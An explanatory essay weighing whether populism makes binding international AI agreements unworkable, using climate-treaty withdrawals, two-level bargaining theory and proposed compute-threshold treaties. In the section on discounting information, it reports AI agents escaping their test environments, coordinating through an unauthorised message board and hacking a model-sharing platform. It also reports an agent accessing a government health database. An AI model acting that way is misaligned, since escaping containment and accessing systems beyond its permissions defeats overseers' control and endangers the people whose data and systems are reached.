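# Populism and the Feasibility of International Agreements on AI: What Climate Treaties Show

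## What populism is and how a state becomes bound by a treaty

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would be a promise among states to limit or supervise the most capable AI systems. Like any treaty, it would have to survive changes of government in the countries that made it. Many voters and leaders now distrust deals that officials and experts make for them, and people often call that distrust populism. Whether states can make and keep binding agreements on AI under those conditions is an open question. Climate treaties offer a long record to judge by. The first global one dates from 1992, and countries have since joined later agreements, left them and fought over them in domestic politics.

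The United States' history with the Paris Agreement of 2015, in which almost every country sets its own target for cutting greenhouse gases, illustrates the difficulty. The United States signed on 22 April 2016, according to 21st Century Chronicle. Five weeks later Donald Trump, then the presumptive Republican candidate for president, told an audience of energy executives, "We're going to cancel the Paris climate agreement", according to DW's *Trump unveils 'America first' energy plan* (2016). His campaign's summary, *Donald J. Trump Formal Address On Energy* (2016), contrasted his "America First" programme with a "Donor First" agenda that it said would enrich special interests at the expense of the lower and middle classes.

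After winning the election, Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, saying, "I was elected to represent the citizens of Pittsburgh, not Paris" (Abramson, 2017, *President Trump Will Withdraw U.S. From Paris Agreement*). The exit took effect in November 2020, and Joe Biden brought the country back in February 2021. A second exit was "a key campaign pledge" of Trump's, according to The Wire, and it took effect on 27 January 2026. Governments that had negotiated with one American administration have since had to adjust to three reversals.

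### What makes a politician a populist

Most scholars now start from the definition in Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser's *Populism* (2017), which describes populism as a "thin-centered ideology" that divides society into two camps, "the pure people" and "the corrupt elite", and holds that politics should express the general will of the people. The division is moral, so wealth and office do not by themselves put anyone in the elite. Mudde (2021), in *Populism in Europe*, uses this point to explain how leaders as rich as Silvio Berlusconi in Italy or Thaksin Shinawatra in Thailand can be populists. Populists who win power can keep attacking the elite by redefining who belongs to it, as Hugo Chávez did when, as president of Venezuela, he blamed an economic elite for frustrating his plans.

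Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser name two opposites of populism, elitism and pluralism. Like populists, elitists divide society into the elite and the people, but they trust the elite and fear the people. Pluralists see many overlapping groups with legitimate interests and expect politics to find a compromise among them. A politician who merely courts votes or abuses opponents is not a populist by this definition.

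"Thin-centred" means that populism's core ideas are too few to settle policy. Belief in a good people and a corrupt elite does not determine what a government should do about taxes, borders or carbon, so populists nearly always combine it with a fuller set of ideas, which Mudde calls the host ideology. The Alternative for Germany combines populism with nativism, the belief that a state belongs to its native group and that outsiders threaten it. Syriza in Greece combined it with socialism. In Latin America it was combined with free-market economics in the 1990s and with the radical left in the 2000s. Mudde adds that the host ideology usually comes first and that populism is often only a minor part of the explanation for these parties' success. Populism may likewise be only a minor part of the reason a populist government leaves a treaty.

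Nationalism is what people most often mistake for populism. Nationalists set the nation against outsiders, while populists set the people against an elite that usually belongs to the same nation. The two overlap when "the people" means the nation, and one politician can use both. Trump's line about Pittsburgh and Paris is primarily nationalist because it sets compatriots against foreigners. The "Donor First" line is populist because it is about rich Americans who buy policy from other Americans. Sovereigntists believe that national institutions answerable to national voters should make all binding decisions, and they can object to a treaty on that ground without thinking anybody corrupt.

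Populists take their policies from a host ideology, so left and right populists can want opposite things from the same agreement. One populist can attack a climate treaty as a scheme by cosmopolitan officials against coal miners, while another can attack the lack of a strong treaty as the work of oil companies that have bought the government.

Hardly any politicians call themselves populists, so researchers have to decide who counts as one. Some train coders to read leaders' speeches and grade how far the speeches set a virtuous people against a wicked elite. Others survey specialists on each country, or review the scholarly literature and list the leaders most of it describes as populist. Each method needs a cut-off to classify leaders as populist or not, although populist rhetoric is a matter of degree and a leader may use more of it in a campaign than in office.

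Scholars disagree about the definition of populism, although Schroeder (2020) calls the "thin ideology" view "something of an orthodoxy". Economists who studied Latin America in the 1980s took populism to mean reckless spending followed by inflation and painful cuts. Alberto Fujimori, the free-market president of Peru whom Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser count as a populist, fits that definition poorly. Other scholars define populism by a charismatic leader with a direct tie to followers, or by a style of deliberate bad manners. Some American historians use the word as praise for almost any progressive mass movement.

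How a coder classifies a single party can greatly change a country's measured populist vote. Mudde puts the populist share of Hungary's last national vote before 2021 at 71.2 per cent, the highest in his survey of the European Union and Britain. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, accounts for 47.9 points of that, but Mudde calls it nativist first and populist second. A coder who excluded Fidesz for that reason would get 23.3 per cent, below Mudde's European average of 25.5.

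### From negotiation to withdrawal

States bind themselves to a treaty in stages. Officials first negotiate a text. By signing it, a government shows that it accepts the text and intends to seek approval at home, but under most modern treaties signing does not yet bind the state. The state then ratifies the treaty through its domestic approval process. To complete ratification, it exchanges formal documents with its treaty partner or, if there are many parties, deposits one with a depositary such as the Secretary-General of the United Nations. The treaty enters into force once enough states have done this. The Paris Agreement required 55 parties that together produced at least 55 per cent of the world's emissions.

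From that point the state must comply, but what compliance involves varies considerably between agreements. A hard commitment is a precise legal obligation backed by penalties or by verification, the means by which states check that others are complying. Under pledge and review, the design used in the Paris Agreement, each state chooses its own target and the others only examine its progress.

Withdrawal is the last stage, and it is usually lawful. In an article for Good Authority, the political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas set out the routes available under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A state can use the treaty's exit clause, obtain the agreement of all the other parties, or point to a fundamental change in the circumstances on which its consent rested. In practice, it normally gives notice and waits, without needing anyone's permission. Von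 Borzyskowski and Vabulas do not find populism to be the main reason states leave international organisations.

How long a state must wait to leave a treaty depends on the treaty's wording. Under the clause reproduced in the United Nations' notice *Paris Agreement* (2025), which records the second American exit, a state may give notice once the agreement has been in force for it for three years, and it leaves one year after giving notice. The three-year period was still running in 2017, so the exit Trump announced that summer took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after he stood for re-election. By January 2025 the three years had passed, and only the one-year wait remained. The United States rejoined faster than it left either time, lodging its acceptance on 20 January 2021 and becoming a party again thirty days later.

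### How the United States joins and leaves

The word "treaty" has a narrower meaning in American law than in international law. It covers an agreement that the executive negotiates and signs, two-thirds of the Senate approves, and the president then ratifies (Mulligan, 2023, *International Law and Agreements*). Thirty-four of the 100 senators can therefore block a treaty. The Senate can also attach conditions that the president must accept in order to ratify it. For many treaties, Congress must pass a further law before American courts can enforce them.

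Presidents usually use executive agreements instead, which bind the country under international law without the Senate's two-thirds vote. Mulligan cites estimates that these make up more than 90 per cent of American international agreements. Some rest on a law that both houses of Congress have passed, as the North American Free Trade Agreement did. Others rest on an earlier treaty or on the president's own constitutional powers. Barack Obama's administration joined Paris by executive agreement. The Senate did approve the parent treaty, the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, in 1992, as Reason notes.

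The Constitution contains no rule for leaving a treaty. Few people doubt that a president can end an agreement that rested on presidential authority alone. For treaties that the Senate approved, the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) describes a gradual shift of power to the president. In the nineteenth century, presidents generally acted together with Congress or the Senate to end these treaties. In 1899 William McKinley's administration ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland on its own, and during the twentieth century unilateral withdrawal became the norm.

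The Justice Department went further in 2020, after Trump gave notice of leaving the Open Skies Treaty, on surveillance flights, without first giving Congress the 120 days' warning that a 2019 law required. The department argued that the law was unconstitutional because only the president has the power to withdraw. Congress took the opposite position in 2023, when it passed the first statute that bars a president from withdrawing from a particular treaty unilaterally. The statute covers only the treaty behind NATO, the Western military alliance. Nobody knows whether it would hold up in court, because courts have so far dismissed challenges to presidential withdrawals without deciding who has the power.

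In practice, sixty-seven senators must agree before a treaty can bind the United States, but the president alone can withdraw from it. For example, Trump announced in January 2026 that the country would leave the climate convention, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. A notice from the United Nations (2026) lists the exit date as 27 February 2027. Sending the Paris Agreement to the Senate would have made it much harder to join, but it is less clear that it would have made it harder to leave.

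### Bargaining at two tables

Foreign governments know all this when they negotiate with the United States. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam 1988) is the standard account of how such knowledge shapes a negotiation. Putnam describes a leader negotiating at two tables at once, one with foreign counterparts and the other with legislators, parties and interest groups at home. A deal has to be acceptable at both. He calls the set of all deals that would win the necessary majority at home in a yes-or-no vote a country's "win-set". He also counts informal approval as "ratification", so a trade union or the public can withhold it.

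Two invented countries, Arland and Borland, are negotiating how many foreign inspections a year each must allow at its largest data centres. Arland's parliament dislikes inspectors and will approve any number up to six. Borland's parliament distrusts Arland and will approve nothing below four. Both parliaments would approve four, five or six, so a deal is possible.

Now a party in Arland campaigns against foreign inspectors, and the most that parliament will approve falls to four. The two countries can still agree on four, the number that suits Arland best, and Arland's negotiator can truthfully say that parliament will accept no more. If the limit falls to three, no number can win approval in both countries, and the talks fail even if both negotiators want them to succeed.

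Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government chooses to break a promise it could keep, from involuntary defection, in which a leader signs in good faith but cannot get the deal approved at home. Partners may struggle to tell them apart, and fear of either can prevent an agreement. Involuntary defection is more likely when the win-set, the range of deals that could be approved at home, is narrow. A two-thirds rule for ratification narrows it, as does having little to lose if talks fail, which Putnam thinks is typical of large, self-sufficient countries like the United States. Public controversy often narrows it too, because it draws in people who worry less about ending up with no agreement. Woodrow Wilson hoped public attention would help in 1919, when he toured the country to rally support for the Treaty of Versailles, but the Senate still rejected it.

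Domestic division can also help governments reach international agreements. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany promised to stimulate its economy and the United States promised to lift controls on its oil prices. In each government, a minority already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, and the summit gave it the leverage to win. Putnam judges that neither foreign pressure nor domestic support would have been enough alone.

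His model is mostly about reaching a deal, but the trouble with Paris came afterwards. Arland and Borland might both ratify five inspections, and two years later Arland might elect a government that will tolerate only three. In *Politicizing International Cooperation*, De Vries, Hobolt and Walter (2021) also question the assumption in two-level models that governments can predict how voters at home and abroad will react. Survey answers from 23 countries in 2013 suggest that such predictions are hard. Some 68 per cent agreed that international bodies should have the right to enforce solutions to problems like pollution, yet 48 per cent thought that such bodies take too much power from national governments, and only 37 per cent wanted their country to follow decisions that its government opposed. People with such mixed feelings are open to persuasion, so a campaign can partly create the win-set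 that a negotiator faces. De Vries and colleagues find that such campaigns can stabilise international cooperation as well as disrupt it.

There are four competing views of what populism means for international agreements on AI. The first is that it rules out binding agreements, because voters and leaders who see a treaty as the work of a corrupt elite will reject or abandon it. The second is that populism matters little compared with rivalry between states and conflicting interests, including the temptation to free ride, which means benefiting from other states' restraint without exercising any. The third is that popular anger at AI companies could supply the majority that an agreement needs. The fourth is that governments can keep enough support for an agreement to last by shaping policy to meet populist demands, for example with compensation or a public say in decisions.

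## Which international agreements on AI exist and what the proposed ones would require

No international agreement yet limits how powerful an AI system a country may build, so nobody can test the four views on AI directly. Most of what governments have agreed is soft law, meaning declarations and principles that create no legal obligation. In 2024 a United Nations advisory body noted that there were "hundreds of guides, frameworks, and principles" but no comprehensive global framework to coordinate them. Natorski (2025) writes in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that only a few states take part continuously in the most significant efforts.

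The European Union's AI Act binds companies that sell in the 27 member states, but it is EU legislation, which the members passed under treaties they had already ratified. The governments of the United States and China have no obligations under it. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a UN panel's finding that the United States holds roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China roughly 15 per cent. An agreement on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, would be of little use without these two countries.

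### Summit declarations and the United Nations

At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" (quoted in Natorski) but set no limits on anyone. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, China attended but did not join the ministers' statement.

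China signed the declaration from the Paris summit of February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons. JD Vance, the American vice-president, warned in his speech there that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the text gave too little practical detail on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. A year later in New Delhi, more than eighty countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration built on voluntary initiatives, although the American delegation rejected global governance of AI at the same summit. Neither declaration was binding, so the refusals in 2025 were objections to what the text endorsed or left out, not to any legal duty.

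The United Nations has since set up a scientific panel and a forum for governments. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and a three-year mandate. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented a first report in July 2026. They declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. The forum, called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and was open to all 193 member states. The United States took part at working level, through a White House adviser. The dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, and its current mandate covers no later meetings.

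Before the Geneva session, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group that ranked building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. That is a bad sign for a restrictive treaty, because governments would have to negotiate it.

Company leaders have gained a place in this diplomacy. France invited AI executives to a working lunch with heads of government at the G7 summit in June 2026. A new UN-backed commission of about 44 members brings presidents and prime ministers together with executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and others. Political scientists would describe much of this as elite coordination, which means agreement among officials, experts and company leaders with little public involvement.

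### Rival groupings and direct talks

China and the United States each lead an international grouping on AI. In Shanghai in July 2026, China and 28 other countries signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, so its purpose is to spread AI rather than restrain it. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group based on a non-binding declaration of December 2025 on securing supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. The declaration had 24 signatories after a summit in June 2026.

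After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen that November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

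Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reported that no written statement from the talks contained this. Legislatures cannot ratify an oral understanding that the two sides describe differently, and inspectors cannot check compliance with it. The incident channel is more practical because one government could use it to warn the other of an accident, but it does not oblige either government to prevent accidents.

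### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, adopted a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. It is the closest thing to hard law on AI between states, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) calls it the first legally binding international treaty on AI. In a framework convention, states accept broad duties first and can work out the details in later protocols. The UN climate convention of 1992 has the same design.

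Parties to the AI convention must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention excludes national defence, lets states exempt activities that protect their national security, and mostly does not apply to research on systems that are not yet in use. States can also choose whether to apply its rules directly to private companies or deal with them by other means. A company training a new frontier model is doing private research on a system not yet in use, so much of what a frontier AI treaty would cover falls outside the convention.

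The convention enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. Joe Biden's administration signed it in September 2024, but the United States has not ratified it. China has not signed it. States report on their compliance to a conference of the parties, which has no inspectors of its own.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX). The title is misleading, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies promised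 internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards.

The accord's only parties are companies and the US government, so it is not an international agreement. Other states have no obligations under it and no standing to complain if a company violates it. It is not legally binding in the United States either. The White House was considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, but that would make it an American regulation, which a later administration could repeal without notifying other countries.

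The original text contained no dates, but the companies and Trump's AI task force agreed on some in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. Stan points out that the auditors have no binding deadline for finishing their work.

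### A treaty with a compute threshold

A hard agreement would need an obligation precise enough that violations can be identified, a way to check compliance, a consequence for cheating and a rule for leaving. Two proposals show how much such agreements could differ. Both start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). More compute tends to produce a more capable model. The chips that supply it are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, so governments can count and trace them.

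In March 2025, Scholefield and colleagues published their proposal for a conditional treaty, which would let developers keep training models above a compute threshold as long as auditors found the risk acceptable. The proposals they reviewed set the threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Scholefield and colleagues would instead have AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, set the threshold and revise it as training methods improved.

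A developer above the threshold would have to let an institute or another public body examine its model at intervals during training, with access to the model's inner workings as well as its answers. Accredited private firms could audit the company's security and risk management. If the institutes judged a model's risk unacceptable, the state would have to ensure that development paused. The rules would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and Scholefield and colleagues think they would work only if both the United States and China joined.

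The proposal then depends on the institutes' judgement, and Scholefield and colleagues concede that testing is immature. Small changes to the wording of a test can significantly change the result, and Britain's institute says that tests cannot certify a system as safe. States would also have to trust each other's testers, because an institute may get the deepest access only to models from its own country. Beijing would then have to accept an American institute's verdict on an American model, and vice versa. When the proposal appeared, China had no official national institute, though researchers had identified five Chinese bodies that together did similar work.

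Current American policy leans against such a treaty. According to Tanner and colleagues, an executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release and expressly rules out mandatory licensing. A president who wanted to join one would probably need Congress to pass a law before any official could order a company to stop training.

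States would detect secret training mostly by tracking chips. Sellers would report transfers, cloud providers would report how much compute their customers use, and customs and financial records would show where hardware went. Satellites and electricity use can reveal large data centres, and inspectors could visit routinely or when someone suspected a violation. Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial intelligence the most feasible method, followed by remote sensing and then inspections. They rank monitoring devices built into chips last because these need more research.

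The proposal contains no penalty for a state that breaks the rules. Each government would enforce them on its own developers, and a government that stopped would risk little more than suspicion. Scholefield and colleagues see more promise in rewards, especially trade and a share in AI's benefits. One scheme they discuss would require members to restrict trade in AI products with states that fail to meet international standards.

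Their proposal has no exit rule either, which would matter a good deal after a change of government. The Vienna Convention lets a state leave such a treaty with a year's notice if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A government determined to leave could argue that the right was implied.

### A treaty prohibiting superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a much stricter treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and they believe that developers are not on course to make it safe before they build it.

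Each member would promise not to develop superintelligence and, since nobody knows how much training would produce it, not to move materially towards it. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. Smaller runs would need no permission. Companies already exceed the upper limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale.

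A limit on training would not work for long by itself. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that pace, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and its makers could then train it without telling anyone. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training of general-purpose models and into better AI chips, but allows applications such as medical diagnosis.

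In their draft, Scher and colleagues focused on training new models, partly because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research very much. That premise is now dated, because AI systems do a growing share of that research. A treaty drafted today might also have to police the use of existing models, which Scher and colleagues expect to be much harder to verify.

For verification, members would have to move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together were worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s can perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so the largest unmonitored cluster would have to run continuously for two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but only for about a week to reach 10²². Linking many small clusters together could be faster, which is one reason the draft restricts research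 into decentralised training.

States would also gather intelligence, interview researchers and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Inspectors could make up to 20 visits a year to suspected sites in any one country, which would have 24 hours to let them in. These visits would require consensus on an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries run their own checks and giving them everything the treaty's technical body learns.

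A state accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. The council could then require extra monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions, although the consensus rule would probably protect the council's own members from these measures too. The draft also authorises "Protective Actions", under which any member with credible evidence that a country was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities involved, whether or not that country had joined. The other members would agree not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues treat force as a last resort but consider the threat of it central to making the treaty work.

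The treaty would have no end date, but a member could leave on 12 months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests". The wording comes from arms control. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) quotes nearly the same clause from the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, which required six months' notice.

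Scher and colleagues add a requirement that a departing state surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment during the year of notice. Other members could still attack it later if it tried to build superintelligence. When the United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time, it only had to give notice and wait a year. Leaving this treaty would also mean giving up an industry, if it complied with the exit terms. A government willing to break those terms would face sanctions or force, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

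Most states would give up much of their freedom of decision as soon as they joined. The Executive Council could amend the treaty without the consent of the other members, who could only make recommendations. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. They suggest building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

The table scores each instrument from 0 (none) to 3 (strong). The scores are rough judgements, and the two proposals are scored as if states had adopted them as written. So far the United States and China have both joined only instruments that require almost nothing of them.

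| Instrument | Binding force | Precision | Verification | Participation by the United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit declarations, 2023–2026 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2: both at Bletchley and New Delhi, only the US at Seoul, only China at Paris |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2: open to all UN members, with the US at working level |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 1: founding agreement signed | 0 | 0 | 1: China only |
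| US-China dialogue, incident channel and leaders' talks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3: both |
| Council of Europe convention | 2: binds states that ratify, with wide exemptions | 1 | 1: states report on themselves | 1: US signature only |
| White House Accord (domestic) | 0 | 1: dated steps, but companies set the standards | 1: auditors hired by the companies | 0: not open to other states |
| Conditional AI safety treaty (proposed) | 2: no penalty for states | 2: threshold left to institutes | 2 | 0: neither has joined |
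| Treaty prohibiting superintelligence (proposed) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0: neither has joined |

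## The case that populism rules out binding agreements

Sovereigntists and internationalists agree on little else, but both expect populism to defeat any binding agreement on AI. Sovereigntists think this would be right, because such an agreement would take decisions away from national voters. Internationalists fear this outcome because they want states to manage shared problems through common institutions.

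### The sovereigntist argument

Suppose a national law limits the size of the AI models companies may train. Voters who come to dislike the limit can elect a legislature that repeals it. If a treaty sets the limit instead, the new legislature cannot change it without the other parties' agreement, so the country must accept the limit or leave the treaty. Sovereigntists see this as a loss of democratic control even when the limit is sensible.

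The loss is greater if the treaty creates a body that can make new rules. In the superintelligence treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, an Executive Council led by the United States and China could amend the terms without the other members' consent. Brazilians who objected to an amendment could not vote out the officials who made it.

An AI treaty would also rely heavily on experts, since few other people can judge whether a model is dangerous. Sovereigntists object that experts have interests too. An institute that finds serious risks can expect more money and authority than one that finds none, and its staff may hope to work for the companies they examine. These incentives matter even if the experts are honest, and the people who would bear the burden of the resulting restrictions cannot dismiss the experts.

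Finally, sovereigntists deny that one government's consent should bind a people permanently. Ordinary laws also outlast the legislatures that pass them, but a later majority can repeal them with little penalty. Under the superintelligence treaty's exit terms, voters in 2045 would have to give up much of their country's AI industry to withdraw the consent that a government gave in 2027.

### What American officials have argued

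Donald Trump's administration has made parts of this argument repeatedly. In September 2025 his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He added that a better future would come from the freedom of citizens, "the prudence and cooperation of statesmen" and the sovereignty of nations, according to a United Nations transcript. A month later, the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) called efforts to control AI through global bodies "counterproductive" and insisted that AI governance "must respect national sovereignty".

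Michael Kratsios made the fullest version of this case in New Delhi in February 2026. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he argued that governance has to serve the needs of particular people, "and so it must be local". He warned other governments against joining efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination", and against trading their capacity to innovate for "the self-satisfaction of technocrats". He also claimed that a focus on safety and speculative risks "entrenches incumbents" and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy.

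Trump was harsher at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, dismissing international control of AI as a "globalist scheme", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The next day, Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

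Only some of this is populist. The attacks on technocrats and incumbents set ordinary people against an elite, but self-determination is a sovereigntist theme, and there was also a good deal of salesmanship. In New Delhi, Kratsios also announced programmes to help other countries buy American AI. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, promoted "innovation sovereignty" that June, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He meant a country's ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, which has little to do with who makes its rules.

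The administration also doubts that the danger is real. Kratsios has called existential risk an ideological fixation, and CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* partly attributes the American position to this scepticism. A government that thinks a danger is imaginary will refuse limits no matter who writes them. These speeches therefore show how officials justify their refusal, but they are weak evidence that populism caused it.

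The officials also accepted some rules and international commitments. In New Delhi, Kratsios said that some regulation was necessary to earn public trust in AI, and the United States endorsed the summit's declaration, as Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* points out. The October 2025 statement that rejected UN control of AI also called compliance with arms control agreements "essential" and asked all UN members to hold violators to account. The administration evidently accepts that some treaties should bind states.

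The case for local control is weakest outside the countries that build frontier AI. Without a treaty, voters in Sierra Leone will live with decisions made in Washington, Beijing and a few company headquarters, and they cannot vote out the people who make them either. Their foreign minister told the Security Council in 2025 that a global framework was needed because a few countries and private companies had such "immense power over the rest of the world", according to the United Nations transcript. Sovereigntists make much the same complaint about unaccountable power, but they use it to argue against binding agreements.

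### Three ways populism could block cooperation

The internationalists' fear rests on claims about how populist voters and leaders behave. The political scientist Jon Pevehouse set out three mechanisms in 2020, when governments were failing to cooperate against COVID-19. He offered them as hypotheses, so statistical tests are needed to show whether populist governments leave and undermine agreements more often than other governments.

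#### Discounting information

International bodies often help governments cooperate by supplying information. In several survey experiments, people became more willing to support a policy when they learned that an international institution had endorsed it. But Pevehouse expects populists to ignore information from an institution they think belongs to a self-serving elite, even when it favours their own side. Public criticism of a government that breaks its promises would probably fail for the same reason, and a populist leader might even be proud of being criticised.

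According to the Center on International Cooperation, the UN's scientific panel on AI described in September 2026 how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Before hearing the panel's warning, two voters might each put the chance that such agents are seriously dangerous at 10 per cent. One believes the panel would issue a warning 90 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 10 per cent of the time if it were not. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, her estimate rises to 50 per cent. The other thinks the panel would do so 90 per cent of the time in either case, because warnings justify its existence, so his estimate stays at 10 per cent.

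Neither more warnings nor reassurance from the same panel would persuade the second voter, because he thinks its findings have nothing to do with the facts. He is reasoning correctly from that view, so explaining the science more clearly would not help. Voters like him may still listen to their own prime minister, particularly about their own country's records. On the day the Security Council discussed frontier AI, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health database. Populism is therefore a bigger obstacle to a treaty that relies on an international panel to persuade the public than to one that national leaders are themselves willing to defend.

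#### Resisting delegation

A state that joins any agreement gives up some freedom to make its own decisions. Pevehouse argues that populists will find this especially hard to accept because they think that the people should govern and that officials of an international organisation are not part of the people. Some voters who are not populists share this reluctance. A survey he cites, by Hahm and colleagues, found that letting outside arbitrators settle disputes was a particularly unpopular part of a proposed trade agreement between the United States and the European Union.

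Foreign inspectors in a data centre would be an unusually visible sign of what a country gives up by joining a binding agreement. Under the superintelligence treaty, they could arrive at a suspected site with 24 hours' notice, and their findings could lead to the shutdown of a business that employs local people. A populist politician could ask who elected the inspectors without having to argue about whether the site was breaking the rules.

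Even so, people who object to foreign officials may really object to what those officials decide. Madsen and colleagues ran a survey experiment in five European countries on rulings by international courts. Respondents cared more about whether they agreed with a ruling than about whether a foreign court had overruled a national one. Inspection would also be mutual, so foreign inspectors would enter Chinese data centres as well as American ones. An American who distrusts foreign inspectors probably distrusts China's government too.

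#### Opposing gains for elites and foreigners

In Pevehouse's third mechanism, populists expect the benefits of an agreement to go to the elites who negotiate it, and they may reject a deal that would help them if it would help elites more. He finds this pattern on both the left and the right. Bernie Sanders opposed the successor to the North American Free Trade Agreement, saying it did too little for workers and family farms, while Trump blamed globalisation for enriching a financial elite. Nationalist populists also worry about gains to other countries.

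AI rules could easily favour established companies. If audits and monitoring cost $50 million for each large model, a company with a $10 billion budget would spend half a per cent of it on compliance, while a start-up with $100 million would spend half. A compute threshold would spare companies that train only small models, but it would not help a start-up trying to catch up with the leaders. The superintelligence treaty might also protect incumbents, because its ban on large training runs would leave existing models in use while preventing new competitors from training models as large. But the ban would also prevent incumbents from building anything larger, a serious loss for a company that has promised its investors growth.

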